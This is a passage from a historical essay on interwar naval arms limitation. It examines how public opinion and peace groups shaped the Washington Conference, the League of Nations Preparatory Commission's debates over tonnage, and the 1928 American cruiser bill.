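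Most of the negotiating that followed was less open. Reporters could attend seven of the conference's 59 official sessions, by Raza's count. The delegates released transcripts of other large sessions but did much of the bargaining in small private meetings.

### The Advisory Committee

Elihu Root, a former secretary of state and another of the American delegates, had suggested the Advisory Committee as a means of monitoring and influencing public opinion, although it looked like a way of giving citizens a voice. Harding appointed politicians, defence officials and four women, along with Herbert Hoover, then secretary of commerce, whose job was to keep the politicians in line. He left out pacifists and most members of peace groups. Fanning concludes that the committee served Hughes's purpose by drawing criticism away from him and keeping independent peace groups from interfering. The National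 Council for the Limitation of Armaments and the Foreign Policy Association both attacked it for shutting out contrary views.

One former adviser to the delegation was as unimpressed by the advisers' role as the peace groups were, though he agreed with them about very little else. He was a navalist who thought the treaty a British triumph. In a talk printed by the U.S. Naval Institute, he said he had learned less from the work than people might expect, since the delegation relied on its advisers "only to a small extent".

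The Advisory Committee, which the president had picked, did prove useful to Hughes over submarines. Britain wanted to abolish them and appealed to the American public on the ground that they were inhumane. This was a promising argument because German submarines had brought the United States into the war. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Submarines and Disarmament Conferences* describes how the American delegates countered this appeal by putting on record the committee's opinion that navies should keep submarines.

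### Bargaining at two tables

The political scientist Robert Putnam described this kind of diplomacy in 1988 as a "two-level game". A negotiator bargains with foreign governments at one table and, at another, with the people at home who must approve any deal. Putnam calls all the deals they would approve the negotiator's "win-set". Two governments can agree only if their win-sets overlap. A wide win-set makes agreement easier, but a narrow one can be an advantage, because the negotiator can truthfully say that his legislature will accept nothing less. Win-sets are wider when the alternative to a deal looks worse, so people who dread an arms race will accept more deals than people who expect to win one.

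American naval planners insisted that Japan have no more than 60 per cent of American capital-ship strength, and Japanese planners wanted at least 70. Negotiators resolved the dispute by adding a promise not to fortify most of the Pacific islands. American officers protested that they could no longer defend the Philippines, but Hughes accepted the promise because he believed that Congress would never pay for major bases there or on Guam anyway.

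American code-breakers were reading Tokyo's cables, which helped Hughes judge how far Japan would go. The cables confirmed press reports about what Japan would want in exchange for the lower ratio. In Putnam's model, negotiators usually have to guess at each other's win-sets, but the cables gave Hughes evidence of Japan's.

It is harder to say whether public opinion strengthened or weakened the Americans. Their main threat was to build more warships. The United States had fifteen capital ships under construction, some barely begun and others nearly finished, and more money than any other country. But Thomas Buckley, in a chapter of Goldstein and Maurer's *The Washington Conference, 1921-22* (1994), doubts that Congress would have paid to finish them, let alone to build the smaller ships that a battle fleet needs. Finishing them would also have achieved little if Britain and Japan had completed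 their own programmes. Buckley gives an estimate that the ratio of capital-ship tonnage in 1928 would then have been 10 for the United States, 11 for Britain and 9 for Japan, compared with the 10, 10 and 6 set by the treaty.

The American public was tired of paying for warships, which undermined the threat of a naval buildup that was supposed to make other countries negotiate. Harding responded by making the threat conditional. Congress might refuse to pay for a race that America had started, but it would find it much harder to refuse after Britain and Japan had publicly turned down a generous offer. The size of the offer pleased voters who wanted disarmament and would have justified rearmament if the offer had failed. Britain and Japan accepted, so nobody knows whether Congress would have voted the money.

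The speech also weakened Hughes's bargaining position. The former member of the Advisory Committee pointed out that Hughes had revealed his whole plan and kept nothing back to trade. The Republicans had defeated Wilson's League and needed an international success of their own, so a failed conference would have hurt them badly at home. Japanese newspapers had printed the demand about fortifications before Japan's delegation sailed, and in the former member's view, Hughes had to meet it if he wanted a treaty. He had less freedom to walk away than Harding's tough talk suggests, because he had raised American hopes so high.

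Publicity swayed other governments most when they already wanted most of what Hughes was offering. Buckley says that Hughes made it difficult, but not impossible, for Britain and Japan to reject his proposals totally. The French, however, refused to discuss limits on land armaments without guarantees of their security, and held out for their submarines despite complaints in American newspapers.

### Britain and Japan

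Britain and Japan had no mass campaign like the American one, but both came to Washington. Fanning finds no strong public desire for disarmament in Britain. The LNU and other British peace groups were more interested in the League of Nations than in warships. When the Senate adopted Borah's amendment, the British MP Joseph Kenworthy asked Prime Minister David Lloyd George whether he would stop spending on new ships in response. Lloyd George replied that he had noticed the vote but had not yet received an invitation (Hansard, 1921).

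The public pressure Lloyd George faced over the navy came from press barons who wanted lower spending. Lord Rothermere denounced "the folly of the big battleship" in the Sunday Pictorial, and his brother Lord Northcliffe wanted the money for research into cancer and other diseases. Lloyd George took the attacks seriously enough to offer Rothermere the job of running the navy. Rothermere turned it down, and the post went to Lord Lee, with instructions to cut spending.

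Lloyd George had reasons to negotiate apart from public opinion. He wanted to keep British supremacy at sea, but he told colleagues in December 1920 that a naval race would put Britain "up against the greatest resources in the world". Canada and many of his ministers also disliked the alliance with Japan. The Cabinet overrode him and opened discussions with Washington before deciding whether to renew the alliance.

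In Japan, Ozaki Yukio, a veteran member of the Diet, the country's parliament, proposed naval limitation to the chamber early in 1921. The Diet rejected his proposal by a large majority, and he took his campaign to the newspapers and to public meetings around the country. Fanning thinks that Ozaki persuaded more politicians to call for talks with Washington. But Fanning also says that the Japanese public favoured a strong navy, and that the prime minister, Hara Kei, had just steered a large naval building programme through the Diet.

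Hara had several motives unrelated to Ozaki. Diplomacy alone had not calmed American fears about the Japanese programme, and Britain and the United States might reach an agreement without Japan. He was also concerned about the Japanese army, which could bypass ministers and appeal directly to the Emperor. A naval agreement might bring the cabinet and the admirals closer together and leave the army less room to meddle in foreign policy. An assassin killed Hara eight days before the conference opened, but Japan still signed. Admiral Katō Tomosaburō, the navy minister and chief delegate, had concluded that the country could not afford the naval race and that the essence of national defence was to avoid war with America through diplomacy.

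Britain and Japan attended the Washington Conference without a mass movement forcing them to. They were more worried about American shipbuilding than about their own peace groups. Public opinion was more important in the United States, which had the least need to stop building warships.

### Was Harding pushed?

The older American histories give the public most of the credit for the conference. Charles Hoag, in *Preface to Preparedness* (1941), studied the pressure of public opinion on it, and John Chalmers Vinson, in *The Parchment Peace* (1955), emphasised Borah and the Senate. The books that largely replaced them, Buckley's *The United States and the Washington Conference* (1970) and Roger Dingman's *Power in the Pacific* (1976), pay more attention to what politicians stood to gain. The U.S. Naval Institute's history sides with Dingman, saying that the negotiators were sent to Washington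 for political advantage at home.

These accounts conflict less than they seem to. According to the same history, Harding resisted Borah, wavered as support for disarmament peaked, and then gave in, so his self-interest is not evidence against the public's influence. Dingman's approach explains what Harding did next. After losing the argument over whether to hold a conference, he picked the delegation, made a bigger offer than Borah's supporters expected, and took the credit. The treaties united his party behind him, while Borah complained that they were only a first step.

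Buckley's objection is more damaging to the case for the peace groups' influence, because he accepts that opinion mattered but thinks the public mainly wanted lower taxes. Some people at the time suspected the same. The journalist Ida Tarbell heard men and women saying that the conference would end war. But the official agenda put arms limitation ahead of the disputes in Asia, and Tarbell (1922), in *Peacemakers—Blessed and Otherwise*, wondered whether the delegates would be "a kind of glorified international committee on tax reduction". The steel men Charles Schwab and Elbert Gary approved of the government's course even though they stood to lose orders for armour plate, and most businessmen hoped for tax relief, so it is hard to see a peace movement's influence in their views.

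Bruce Berkowitz argues in *Calculated Risks* that the treaty was unnecessary because voters and legislatures would have kept the three navies from racing without it. John Maurer replies in Goldstein and Maurer that Britain had tried twice in 1919, without success, to get a naval agreement with the United States, and that by the winter of 1920–21 it had reluctantly decided to build. Maurer's argument is stronger, and the Senate's votes in May 1921 also suggest that Congress was not ready to stop building on its own.

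Public opinion had its greatest influence on the conference's agenda. Borah's resolution made naval talks a political issue while Harding was still asking for a big navy, and the votes in Congress made it politically difficult for him to put the talks off. The churches and women's organisations that were active by the spring deserve part of the credit, though we can't tell from the votes how much of the public feeling these groups created and how much they merely reported. Without the campaign there would probably still have been some negotiation over the Anglo-Japanese alliance, but it might have come later and dealt mainly with China and the Pacific islands. The British asked to add those subjects to the American proposal.

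Public opinion contributed to the American decision to sign the naval treaty but had much less effect on the British and Japanese decisions. The Senate approved the treaty by a large majority, two years after rejecting Wilson's Treaty of Versailles.

Public opinion's most surprising influence was on the terms. Campaigners, including the women and church people who wrote to the Advisory Committee, had almost no part in setting them, yet Hughes's offer was so drastic in large part because Harding wanted to satisfy the country. Opinion also affected some details. According to Raza, Theodore Roosevelt Jr., the assistant secretary of the navy, who helped draft the plan, wrote in his diary during the conference that public opinion was behind the form of the treaty that replaced the Anglo-Japanese alliance and the American refusal to adjust the tonnage ratio to suit British methods of ship design.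 A private diary is better evidence of this influence than the fourteen million items of mail. But Roosevelt was recording what officials thought the public would accept, which they could judge without the peace groups.

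## What did the League of Nations achieve on navies between 1926 and 1930?

The League of Nations put no limit on any navy between 1926 and 1930. Its Preparatory Commission spent those years drafting a general disarmament convention for land, sea and air, but the final draft left the figures blank. The naval powers reached their one new agreement of the period, the London treaty of 1930, outside the League. But their delegates had been arguing at Geneva since 1926 about how to measure fleets, and some of what they agreed in London had first come up in those talks.

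### Who sat on the Commission

The Commission grew out of the failure of the Geneva Protocol, the League's plan for combining disarmament with collective security. By September 1925 too few governments had ratified the Protocol, but the League Assembly still asked the Council to prepare for a disarmament conference. The resolution, which the League reprinted in the Commission's final report of December 1930, put off the conference until "satisfactory conditions" of general security existed, as France wanted. In October 1925, at Locarno, Britain and Italy guaranteed the border between France and Germany, and Davies thinks this guarantee made the Commission possible.

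Every member of the League Council had a seat on the Commission, and the Council also invited countries outside the League. The first session was in May 1926, a few months before Germany joined the League. The Soviet Union sent no delegates until late 1927. The United States never joined the League, but President Coolidge accepted the invitation, which surprised Austen Chamberlain, the British foreign secretary. According to Fanning, Coolidge hoped to avoid paying for cruisers and thought the public favoured disarmament. The Americans remained suspicious of the League, and their delegates refused to work with its existing military committees. The Commission therefore reconstituted its panel of experts, with much the same members plus the Americans.

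In a questionnaire, the Council first asked the delegates what "armaments" were, then whether offensive forces could be distinguished from defensive ones and whether merchant fleets had military value. Officers spent much of 1926 answering. A Swedish delegate complained that the officers were "technical experts working under purely political instructions". The Commission took votes, but a government that lost one could enter a reservation and continue as before.

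In the summer of 1926, most of a technical subcommittee voted to compare fleets by total tonnage alone, while Britain, the United States, Chile and Argentina filed a minority report. The Journal de Genève pointed out that the majority included Czechoslovakia, which had no navy, and Poland, which had almost none.

### Total tonnage or tonnage by class?

Britain wanted a separate limit for each class of ship. France and Italy wanted a single limit on each country's whole fleet, which the country could divide among classes as it liked. Fanning explains that a single limit would have let France keep building submarines, its most effective ships, while it lagged in other classes.

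An invented example shows why the British objected to limiting only total tonnage. Suppose two countries each have 120,000 tons of warships. The first has three battleships of 30,000 tons and twenty destroyers of 1,500 tons, while the second has eighty submarines of 1,500 tons. An island that lives on imported food needs battleships of its own to face the first fleet. It needs many small escorts to protect its merchant ships from the second, because battleships are almost useless against submarines. If a treaty limits only total tonnage, the island can't tell which kind of fleet it will face. If the treaty also limits each country's submarines to 10,000 tons in total, neither country can have more than six of that size.

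The French also had a reasonable case. A country with a small budget and a long coast may get more protection from submarines than from a miniature British fleet, and limits on each class of ship might force it to use its tonnage on ships it doesn't want.

In March 1927 the French offered a compromise. Each country would declare its total tonnage and say how it meant to divide this among capital ships, aircraft carriers, surface ships below 10,000 tons, and submarines. It could later transfer tonnage from one class to another if it considered this indispensable and told the League a year before laying down the new ships.

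Suppose a country declares two 30,000-ton battleships, 40,000 tons of smaller surface ships and 20,000 tons of submarines. It then gives up one battleship to build twenty more submarines. The last column applies the rule the Commission adopted in 1930, which added a ceiling for each class that transfers could not exceed. In this example, the ceiling for submarines is 25,000 tons.

| Class (tons) | Declared | After transfer, 1927 proposal | After largest transfer to submarines, 1930 rule |
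|---|---|---|---|
| Capital ships | 60,000 | 30,000 | 55,000 |
| Smaller surface ships | 40,000 | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| Submarines | 20,000 | 50,000 | 25,000 |
| Total | 120,000 | 120,000 | 120,000 |

The 1927 proposal would have given the island a year's warning, plus the time it takes to build a submarine, but no protection against submarines. The British did not accept it. According to the press cable *Arms Limitation*, their own draft would have limited the size and guns of each ship and the number and tonnage of every class.

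The two countries also disagreed about inspection. France wanted the League to supervise any agreement, but Britain and the United States refused. The Commission adjourned in April 1927 with a draft full of reservations.

### Cecil in the Cabinet and out of it

Lord Robert Cecil, the chief British delegate, was also a leader of the League of Nations Union (LNU) and a minister in Stanley Baldwin's Conservative government. Davies counts the appointment of activists to such positions among the ways the disarmament campaign affected governments, but Cecil's experience suggests that an appointment could give a campaigner very little power.

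The Admiralty, the ministry that ran the navy, did not want Cecil to succeed. After the spring session of 1927 he wrote to Chamberlain that the Admiralty had given him no help except what his colleagues had "extorted" from it. He accused William Bridgeman, the minister in charge, of "malevolent neutrality", and said Bridgeman was privately telling people that he would be glad to see the negotiations end.

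Cecil was still hopeful about the three-power cruiser conference that opened at Geneva that June. He expected it to take no more than three weeks, since "even Admirals ought not to be able to spin out a negotiation" for longer when the principles were agreed. He had some reason to think they were. The previous September, he and Hugh Gibson, the chief American delegate, had discussed cruisers privately during a session of the Commission. Admiral Hilary Jones, Gibson's naval adviser, then went to London, where Admiral Beatty, the head of the British navy, agreed "unequivocally" to equality in every class of ship.

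Lisio (2014), in *War at the Peace Table*, argues from Admiralty records that Beatty never intended to keep this promise, and that he misled both the Americans and the British Cabinet to get a conference that he hoped would preserve British superiority. According to Lisio, Coolidge had confidentially offered a formula based on fighting strength, which would have allowed Britain more small cruisers, and Beatty secretly rejected it. Fanning says only that it is unclear how seriously Beatty meant his promise. Even on this more cautious reading, Cecil went into the conference relying on an assurance that many British naval officers did not accept.

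When the conference failed, Cecil resigned. In his letter to Baldwin, he complained about cruisers, the government's earlier rejection of the Geneva Protocol, its refusal of compulsory arbitration, and the Commission's poor progress that spring. His resignation gave the LNU a full-time campaigner with inside knowledge, but it didn't change the policy he had resigned over. Lord Cushendun, who was much less keen on disarmament, took his ministerial post and his place on the Commission. Cecil returned to Geneva as a British delegate only after the 1929 election replaced Baldwin's government with a Labour one.

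### Litvinov's proposal

Soviet delegates first attended the Commission in November 1927. Their leader, Maxim Litvinov, proposed that every country abolish its army, navy and air force, within one year if possible and otherwise within four. According to Davies, the other delegates regarded this as a propaganda stunt. They postponed it to the next session and then rejected it. Litvinov then proposed partial cuts by fixed percentages. The Commission postponed that as well, and in 1929 it decided to continue with its own draft, offering to print the Soviet one as an annex.

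The delegates may have been right about Soviet motives, but a proposal can be sound even if the people making it expect a refusal. A better objection was that, after complete disarmament, the country with the most factories and young men could rearm fastest, and France already worried that Germany had more of both.

This objection was harder for Britain and the United States to use, because Litvinov was asking them to take their own "disarm first" approach to its conclusion. Neither they nor the other naval powers were prepared to go nearly that far. In 1930 the Soviet delegates asked for a 10,000-ton limit on capital ships, and several other delegations wanted to shrink or abolish them, but the Commission kept the Washington figure of 35,000 tons as its illustrative figure. The Soviet delegates also proposed that naval limitation should mean a reduction for every country. After Spain objected,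 the Commission accepted the principle but added the words "so far as possible".

### The Anglo-French compromise of 1928

After five months of private negotiation, Chamberlain told the House of Commons on 30 July 1928 that Britain and France had settled their naval dispute. The news "completely surprised" the House, according to *Naval Limitation*, a press cable sent the next day.

Chilton, in *The British Chargé (Chilton) to the Secretary of State*, the note that took the terms to Washington, listed the four kinds of ship that the two governments proposed to limit:

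- capital ships, of over 10,000 tons or with guns above eight inches
- aircraft carriers of over 10,000 tons
- surface ships of up to 10,000 tons with guns above six and up to eight inches
- submarines of over 600 tons

The Washington treaty already covered the first two classes for its signatories. For heavy cruisers and large submarines, a future conference would set one maximum for all countries, and each country would declare its own figure below that. Chilton did not state what would happen to other ships, but Sartiges said explicitly in *The French Chargé (Sartiges) to the Secretary of State* that ships outside the four classes would have no limit.

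The compromise set no limit on small submarines, which suited France, or on light cruisers, which suited Britain. It did limit the heavy cruisers that American officers wanted for the Pacific. There was also a concession on armies. France wanted to leave trained reservists out of any limit on soldiers, and Britain had opposed this. In *The Chargé in Great Britain (Atherton) to the Secretary of State*, Atherton reported Cushendun's explanation that Britain might withdraw its objection if the naval talks made progress, and that it could probably never have sustained it anyway.

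Cushendun also told the Americans that the newspapers had misunderstood the compromise, which was only a starting point for discussion. But the two governments had not published the terms, so people assumed the worst. On 21 September the newspapers of William Randolph Hearst printed a French diplomatic letter that described the terms. According to The Spectator (1928), the French police gave Hearst's Paris correspondent, Harold Horan, a choice between prison and deportation, and he chose deportation. France expelled Hearst himself two years later, officially for the same leak. The Spectator's *Mr. W. R. Hearst's Expulsion from France* (1930) reports a suspicion that his papers' attacks on the peace treaties were also a reason.

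A week after the leak, the United States rejected the compromise. TIME's *International Point Blank* printed long extracts from the American note. Coolidge and his secretary of state, Frank Kellogg, objected that the plan put no limit on six-inch cruisers, destroyers or small submarines, so it would neither stop competition nor save money. They called it a "new and even more objectionable form" of what Britain had proposed in 1927. They did not object to Britain and France making such an agreement for themselves, but would not have it applied to the United States (*The Anglo-French accord on the Limitation of Naval Armaments*, 1929). The French foreign minister, Aristide Briand, reportedly said "Then the naval compromise is dead" after hearing the note translated (*Death Blow?*, a press cable of 30 September).

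The terms probably mattered more than the leak. In *The Secretary of State to the Chargé in France (Armour)*, Kellogg explained that he had now received the full correspondence between the two governments. He changed his draft note only to cut phrases about not having seen it. The draft dates from after the leak, so the publicity may have sharpened its tone. But its main objection was the one the Americans had raised at Geneva the year before, when there was no secret letter. Cushendun told the British Cabinet that the note merely repeated the known American position and left open the possibility of more talks.

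In Congress, the affair helped supporters of new cruisers. It also left the Commission without an agreed method of limiting navies, and in May 1929 the delegates suspended their session to let the naval powers try again to reach an agreement among themselves.

### A convention without figures

The Commission met again in November 1930, seven months after the London Conference, and finished its draft on 9 December. Seven governments that had taken part in London, including the five main naval powers, supplied a text for almost the whole naval chapter. The other delegates adopted much of it without discussion.

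The result, the League of Nations' *Draft Convention* (1930), combined the French and British methods. Each country would have a total, a planned division by class, and a limited right to transfer tonnage. But the table of totals lists only unnamed countries, lettered A to G, with no figures beside them. According to a note, the figures elsewhere in the chapter, most of them copied from the Washington and London treaties, are only illustrations. The convention's duration in years is also left as *x*.

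Countries with small navies did win some freedom to transfer tonnage. Those with less than about 100,000 tons would be free to transfer it among all their surface ships, and above that size the right would shrink as the fleet grew. The Swedish delegate described these rules as compensation for accepting so many others from treaties Sweden had not signed. The Americans said they assumed the sliding scale would not apply to countries bound by the Washington and London treaties, which would have exempted the largest navies.

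The Commission was always meant to agree on a form with the figures left blank, which a later conference could fill in. But governments could accept a method much more easily when they didn't know how tightly it would restrict them. Italy refused to commit itself to any method before the powers had agreed on the proportions. The German delegate had already dissociated himself from the draft in 1929. The Commission left all the difficult figures to the World Disarmament Conference of 1932.

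### Did letters end the stalemate?

Davies credits public pressure with part of this progress. He finds that when the Commission seemed stuck in 1929–30, thousands of letters to its president helped persuade it to move towards a conference. His research covered more than eighty archives, so the claim deserves some weight. League delegates were aware of public impatience. A Danish delegate warned the League Assembly that the delays were making people suspect "sinister forces" behind the technical difficulties.

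According to the Commission's own report, however, its members stopped work in 1929 because of the naval dispute and resumed once the London Conference had removed the obstacle. The report does not mention letters, but this proves little, since diplomats rarely write in an official report that letters persuaded them. The timing is stronger evidence, because the Commission would not have had to wait for the London Conference if letters had been enough to end the stalemate.

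The letters went to the president, John Loudon, a Dutch diplomat who decided when to resume the session. The public may well have influenced him on that, but he had no power over British cruisers or French submarines. In France, according to Fanning, a few politicians and officers controlled disarmament policy through two interministerial bodies that the military dominated. Letters to Loudon were unlikely to affect them.

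The letters may have helped to produce a meeting and a date for the conference, but they don't explain the agreement on method well. The public wanted the Commission to finish, and the Commission could do so without settling how many ships any country would have. *A Draft Convention!*, a newspaper report of December 1930, appeared under a headline that was a question about whether the people wanted the convention.

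### What the naval powers took from Geneva

The League was useful to the naval powers even when they negotiated outside it. Coolidge called the 1927 cruiser conference partly because the Commission had disappointed him, but he proposed that governments send their existing delegates to the Commission. The League lent the conference its buildings and staff. France stayed away, arguing that the real work was going on in the Commission.

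The League's calendar also gave governments reasons to act. Britain and France negotiated their 1928 compromise so that the Commission could resume progress, and Britain asked the Americans to reply before a League meeting on 3 September. The deadline had no effect, and Cushendun soon told the Americans to ignore it. The April 1929 session was more productive, because Gibson used it to announce a more flexible American position.

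The League idea most likely to have influenced a naval treaty is the transfer of tonnage between classes of ship, which France proposed at the Commission in 1927. The London treaty of 1930 allowed transfers only between light cruisers and destroyers, and only up to 10 per cent of the class receiving the tonnage. Britain could therefore have added 19,220 tons of light cruisers by giving up the same tonnage of destroyers. France had wanted far more freedom than this. The more important bargain in London, between American heavy cruisers and British light ones, came from direct talks between the two governments.

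The 1936 naval treaty's rule on advance notice of shipbuilding may also have come from the Commission. Governments discussed the idea there in 1927, when Italy proposed that countries announce the details of each warship at least six months before laying it down. The 1936 treaty required four months' notice. The resemblance doesn't prove that its negotiators got the idea from the Commission.

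## Did peace groups cut the American cruiser programme of 1928?

Peace groups probably helped to cut the programme but could not stop it. In December 1927 the American navy asked Congress for 71 new ships, and fourteen months later Congress authorised 16. The bill is a better test of the campaigners' influence than the Washington Conference, because they opposed a specific list of ships that members of Congress had to vote on.

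### What the navy wanted

Curtis Wilbur, the navy secretary, asked for the largest building programme since 1916. Papers Past's *American Naval Bill*, a press cable, gives an estimated price for each kind of ship. Converted at five dollars to the pound, the figures are:

| Ships | Price each | Navy's request, December 1927 | House committee's bill, February 1928 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruisers | $17 million | 25 | 15 |
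| Aircraft carriers | $19 million | 5 | 1 |
| Destroyer leaders | $5 million | 9 | 0 |
| Submarines | $5 million | 32 | 0 |
| All ships | | 71 | 16 |
| Total cost | | $725 million | $274 million |

The first total matches Fanning's figure for the navy's request. Fanning gives $224 million for the committee's bill, but this looks like a slip, since another cable, Papers Past's *The American Navy*, put the cost at $274.5 million.

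Wilbur's plan set no dates for building the ships, so he could tell Congress that it did not conflict with President Coolidge's budget. Some members of the House Naval Affairs Committee worried that Congress might authorise a "paper fleet" that nobody would build. In mid-January Fred Britten, a Chicago Republican on the committee, predicted a five-year programme that would cost $740 million and include three more submarines than Wilbur had asked for, the Ashburton Guardian (1928) reported. The navy's senior admiral told the committee that even this was not enough and asked for another 25 per cent, according to Papers Past's *British Navy*.

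### Telegrams and hired lobbyists

The peace groups fought the bill for about eight weeks. The NCPW wrote a handbook for campaigners and hired two lobbyists with experience in the women's trade-union movement and in the Anti-Saloon League, which had campaigned for Prohibition. The Federal Council of Churches asked each of its city federations to get a hundred telegrams from leading citizens. The American Friends Service Committee, a Quaker body, flooded Congress and the White House with letters and telegrams.

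Dorothy Detzer, the executive secretary of the WILPF's American section, focused more narrowly on individual congressmen. She timed her visits to coincide with votes or important speeches, and when a member of the committee annoyed her, she wrote to the WILPF's supporters in his district. In *Dorothy Detzer to Lucia Ames Mead*, an undated letter of early 1928, she reported that one wire to Chicago had produced fifteen telegrams to Britten the same night. Because these came from his own voters, they may have worried him more than far more telegrams from strangers would have.

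Detzer was much less happy about the public hearing. She and the NCPW had considered asking for one with "really big men" as witnesses, but decided against it because they thought they had already won and the committee was in no mood to listen. The World Alliance for International Friendship through the Churches and its allies went ahead without consulting them.

Their witnesses appeared on 15 and 16 February. William Hull, a Quaker professor at Swarthmore College, told the committee that the programme was stirring up hatred of the English among Americans outside Washington. Arthur Brown, a Presbyterian missions official, said army and navy officers had told him that war with Japan was inevitable. The Manawatu Times' *Menace to World Peace* (1928) dismissed this as alarmist hearsay. Linley Gordon of the World Alliance attacked the cost. Britten replied that Gordon "might as well be a member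 of the British Parliament", and Gordon answered that he was born in Australia and had been an American citizen since 1925 (Evening Star, *Americas Naval Programme*, 1928).

Britten then turned to a friendly witness from the Daughters of the American Revolution (DAR), a patriotic women's society. He asked her to recommend a DAR resolution calling on Swarthmore to dismiss Hull. She agreed, and offered Hull to any country that would take him. The committee, which had photographic copies of Detzer's circulars, also asked the DAR to report on the WILPF's activities and finances and on Detzer's salary. Detzer was in the room with an auditor's statement and sent up a note offering to answer, but the committee would not call her. This was part of a wider "Red Scare" directed mainly at women's peace groups in the 1920s (Sklar and Baker, 1998, *How Did Women Peace Activists respond to "Red Scare"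 Attacks*). Britten later told the House that the WILPF was socialistic, communistic and a "real menace" to the government.

Detzer used the attacks to get the WILPF's friends in Pennsylvania to wire Thomas Butler, the committee's chairman, who came from that state. One was a Mrs Lewis, who chaired the WILPF's Pennsylvania branch and also belonged to the DAR. The branch had at first refused to act because its members couldn't believe that a congressional committee had asked for such an investigation. In *Dorothy Detzer to Jane Addams, February 23, 1928* (1928), Detzer wrote that Butler had confirmed the request, and that "we literally have them on the run". The committee adopted the smaller programme the same day.

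### Why did the committee cut the bill?

Britten came close to giving the peace groups credit. When a congressman asked whether they had affected the size of the bill, he avoided a direct answer but said that the committee had drawn up the new version after considerable opposition from "so-called peace societies, pacifists, and communistic societies". The remark is more believable because he had no wish to flatter them. But he also wanted someone to blame for a smaller navy, and during the House debate in March he accused pacifists of keeping the country unprepared.

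The timing, at least, is consistent with the campaign having influenced the cut. In mid-January Britten still expected more ships than Wilbur had requested, but within six weeks the committee had dropped 55 of the 71. The committee is therefore unlikely to have planned the cut all along, even though the navy had asked for a great deal.

The hearing came too late to have started the retreat. On 14 February, the day before Hull testified, Coolidge told reporters that he had already advised Britten and another committee member that cruisers should be built first if Congress did not authorise everything. According to the transcript in the Coolidge Foundation's *Press Conference, February 14, 1928* (1928), he also mentioned "something of a propaganda" against the programme and letters to his office on both sides. So the letters and telegrams could have influenced the committee's decision, but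 the testimony of Hull and Gordon probably did little.

Coolidge's advice helps explain why the committee kept cruisers but dropped the submarines. Another reason for dropping the submarines was that the United States already had more submarine tonnage than any other country. Neither reason explains the loss of ten cruisers and four carriers.

The Evening Star's *America's Navy* (1928) reported two days after the committee's decision that Coolidge thought the reduced programme inadequate, and would have preferred Congress to authorise all 71 ships and build them as money allowed. He wanted to save money by building slowly, but the committee wanted deadlines, which made a long list much more expensive. Britten's programme would have cost $148 million a year for five years. The committee's first version, with all sixteen ships to be finished within six years, would have averaged about $46 million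 a year. The committee soon relaxed this, requiring builders to lay down every ship within three years but setting no deadline for finishing them.

The reduction from 71 ships to 16 overstates what the peace groups gained. The navy had asked for permission to build the 71 with no deadline, so Coolidge or a later president might never have started many of them. The committee's offer of 16 came with a deadline.

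Naval officers may also have hurt their own case. In *Press Conference, January 24, 1928*, Coolidge (1928) complained that the Post Office got more than $700 million a year without trying to alarm anyone, while military men predicted war whenever they wanted money. He saw no reason to think anyone was about to attack the United States. A congressman could have quoted him to justify voting for fewer ships.

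The number fifteen made the smaller bill easy to defend. When representatives of the churches called on Coolidge after the committee's decision, he told them that the new bill would leave the United States with slightly under 300,000 tons of cruisers, which was what its delegates had proposed at Geneva in 1927 (reported in the Coolidge Foundation's *Press Conference, February 28, 1928* (1928)). Ten more 10,000-ton ships would have taken the total to about 400,000 tons, which would have been hard to defend as moderate only six months after asking Britain to accept 300,000. Nobody on the committee is on record as choosing fifteen for this reason.

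Fanning concludes that the peace groups "probably helped force the navy to reconsider", and this seems right. The mail arrived at the right time and gave congressmen a political reason to ask for a smaller programme. But the effect of the campaign is difficult to separate from the effect of the cost, because the campaigners objected to the cost too. The Federal Council of Churches told Coolidge that the programme endangered America's peace proposals and was too expensive. Coolidge thought that a good deal of the opposition was financial, and would disappear once people understood that the government would build the ships only when it had the money.

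### The pact and the cruisers in the Senate

The House passed the smaller bill on 17 March 1928. The Hawera Star's *U.S. Nav Bill* (1928) reported the vote as 237 to 58 and said that representatives of the peace societies left the gallery when they heard the result.

*American Naval Bill* reports that the Senate "rejected" the bill on 26 May by 44 votes to 22, without discussion. Senators can't have defeated it outright, because the Senate passed the same bill the following February. They more likely voted not to take it up before Congress adjourned, as they were in a hurry to attend to their own politics before the party conventions. Coolidge said in September that other business had crowded the bill out.

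The Spectator's *News of the Week* (1928) attached more importance to the delay. It suggested that the Kellogg–Briand Pact, in which governments would renounce war, might win over every civilised country by December and make Congress doubtful about new warships. Many American campaigners hoped for this too. Senator Pat Harrison of Mississippi asked why the country was holding a peace pact in one hand and "a bundle of explosives" in the other.

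But the campaigners disagreed about whether to link the cruisers to the pact. Libby of the NCPW put most of his effort into the cruisers. Detzer complained that he was so intent on destroying the navy programme that he seemed unwilling to take up the "double issue". She had doubts about the pact herself, since the United States was sending marines to Nicaragua while proposing to outlaw war, but she feared another disappointment like the Senate's handling of the World Court. Carrie Chapman Catt, the former suffrage leader who headed the National Committee on the Cause and Cure of War, wanted to get the pact approved and then use it to press for disarmament.

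Campaigners who linked the pact to the cruisers could accuse a senator of hypocrisy for supporting both, but they might also turn supporters of the navy against the pact. Secretary of State Kellogg saw that much of the mail to Congress favoured the pact and opposed the cruisers, and he thought that linking the two would defeat the pact. But if campaigners kept the issues apart, a senator could please them by voting for the pact and then vote for the cruisers.

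When Congress returned in December, the cruiser bill and the pact competed for time. On 19 December Frederick Hale, the chairman of the Senate Naval Committee, moved to take up the bill. George Norris of Nebraska threatened to debate the motion for as long as he could, and William King of Utah tried to bring up the pact instead. The Evening Star's *The Kellogg Pact* (1928) reports that a general uproar followed and that senators then worked out a truce in the cloakroom. They would start on the cruisers once pending business was done and leave the pact until after the holidays. Borah, who was managing the pact, agreed because neither measure could pass before Christmas, but indicated that he would not let the bill through while the treaty waited indefinitely.

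The Senate approved the pact on 15 January 1929, before it voted on the bill, as the peace groups' allies had wanted. According to Papers Past's *Building of Cruisers*, Britten was meanwhile threatening to bypass the Senate by attaching $12.5 million for the cruisers to another bill, to "submerge" what he called a small group of "hungry-looking professional pacifists".

The pact's priority did not save the campaigners from defeat three weeks later. The last fights were over the terms:

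- On 4 February the Senate voted 54 to 28 to keep the deadlines for starting the ships, which Coolidge wanted removed.
- It then refused to reduce the cruisers from fifteen to nine.
- It also added a statement in favour of a treaty on the rights of neutral ships in wartime.

Voteview's *70th Congress > Senate > Vote 152* (1929) records the Senate's final vote as 68 to 12 and dates it to 4 February, but the Poverty Bay Herald's *The Naval Race* (1929) and other cables from Washington give the date as 5 February. The House accepted the Senate's changes on 7 February, and Coolidge signed the bill on 13 February. He then asked for only about half the initial funding that congressional leaders wanted.

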